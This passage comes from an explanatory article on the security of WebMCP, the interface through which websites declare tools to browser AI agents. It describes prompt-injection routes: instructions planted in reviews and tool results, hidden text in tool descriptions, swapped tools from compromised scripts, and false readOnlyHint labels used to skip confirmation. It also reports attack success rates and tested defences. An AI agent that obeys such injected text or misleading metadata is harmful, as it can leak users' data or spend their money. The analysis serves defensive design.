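| Critic | Compares the planned call with the user's request | Yes |

The companion guidance for websites (Chrome for Developers, 2026) adds labels that a site can put on its tools. `untrustedContentHint` marks results that may contain other people's text, and `readOnlyHint` marks tools that don't change anything. The guidance also recommends that sites keep descriptions under 500 characters and share tools only with other origins they trust.

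These labels work best when a site's developer is honest. Chrome's guidance is that agents should assume a tool changes something unless its description or `readOnlyHint` clearly states otherwise. A dishonest developer could set that hint on a tool that spends money to avoid the confirmation. A safer harness would ignore the hint on unfamiliar sites, but users would then have to confirm more actions.

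It is unclear how much a false hint also makes agents more likely to use a tool. Lee and colleagues report that a tool whose only misleading metadata was the hint fooled agents 87% of the time. But that tool was named `audit_logger`, and the harmless-looking tool they compared it with had a different name, so the name may explain much of the effect. In their broader tests, a similar attack worked only 6% of the time.

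Lee and colleagues also tried two defences. One tied each tool's name to the origin that registered it, and the other restricted the data that outside tools could receive. With both in place, the agents still called the attacker's tools in most attempts, but none of the attacks in the table got any data to the attacker. However, the researchers simulated the origins. In a real browser, an outside script in the shop's document has the shop's origin, so the browser would need records like INTACT's to tell whose tool it was.

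### What stays the same

According to the Chrome guidance, injected text threatens agents with or without WebMCP. Most attacks on page-reading agents have a close equivalent for declared tools.

| Threat | With a page snapshot | With declared tools |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a review | The agent reads it on the page | The agent reads it in a tool's result |
| Text the user can't see | ARIA labels, transparent text | Tool names and descriptions |
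| Compromised outside script | Adds or changes a field | Adds or replaces a tool |
| Leak to another site | The agent types the data into a field | The agent passes the data as an input |
| Dishonest shop | Misleading button | Misleading tool |
| Forged element identifier | Can redirect a click | No element identifiers to forge |

Tools do reduce what the agent has to read. An agent that only orders the kettle doesn't need to call `get_reviews`, so Sam's text can't reach it unless the harness also sends a snapshot. When the customer asks about reviews, `untrustedContentHint` marks the text as untrusted, which Prismata would otherwise have to infer from the page's structure.

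Members of W3C's review group disagreed about whether these benefits are enough. Farolino argued that data leaks and injection are problems for agents in general and that a browser interface can't solve them. Matthew Atkinson, one of the reviewers, accepted part of this but replied that building agents into the web platform should improve on how things are now. Farolino is right that blocking WebMCP wouldn't make page-reading agents safer. But WebMCP itself creates a new problem, swapped tools, which its designers can do something about.

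### Sites that never provide tools

The case for declared tools is strongest on sites where customers repeat the same few tasks. A platform can also add these tools to many shops at once. *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare are putting WebMCP into live products. Shopify's storefronts already have tools for searching the catalogue, choosing a version of a product and managing orders. Cloudflare's *Give any website a WebMCP interface* promotes a way to add tools to sites that haven't built their own.

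By early August, developers in the Chrome trial had registered tools about 172 million times from scripts and about 20,000 times from forms. A page can register its tools again at every visit, so a few busy platforms could account for most of the registrations. These counts don't show how many sites have tools or whether agents used them.

Most other sites have less reason to take part. Many owners haven't given their buttons correct names, even though screen-reader users depend on those names. The Chrome team warns that complex sites may need substantial changes, and an agent can't find out whether a site has tools without visiting it. Commercial interest may persuade more owners this time, but probably not for every task, since a shop gains much less from a tool that cancels a subscription than from one that places orders.

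According to Gustafson's *WebMCP Should Prioritize People over Agents*, WebKit objects to WebMCP because it thinks developers should improve the descriptions that people, assistive technology and agents already share. W3C's reviewers worried that some sites might eventually work properly only for agents. *WebMCP is an exciting feature built for the wrong target* (Valkhof, 2026) suggests that browsers show a page's tools to people too, in a separate bar. This would also let customers see what a shop was offering the agent.

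Farolino responds that HTML forms can't express many things modern sites do, such as adding a layer to a picture in an editor. Better HTML also wouldn't remove the repeated reading and clicking that makes long tasks expensive. These are good reasons to have tools, but general-purpose agents will still need to read pages when a site has no tools or lacks the one they need. On a shop with only `order_product`, an agent looking for the returns policy would have to open a snapshot, which would include Sam's review.
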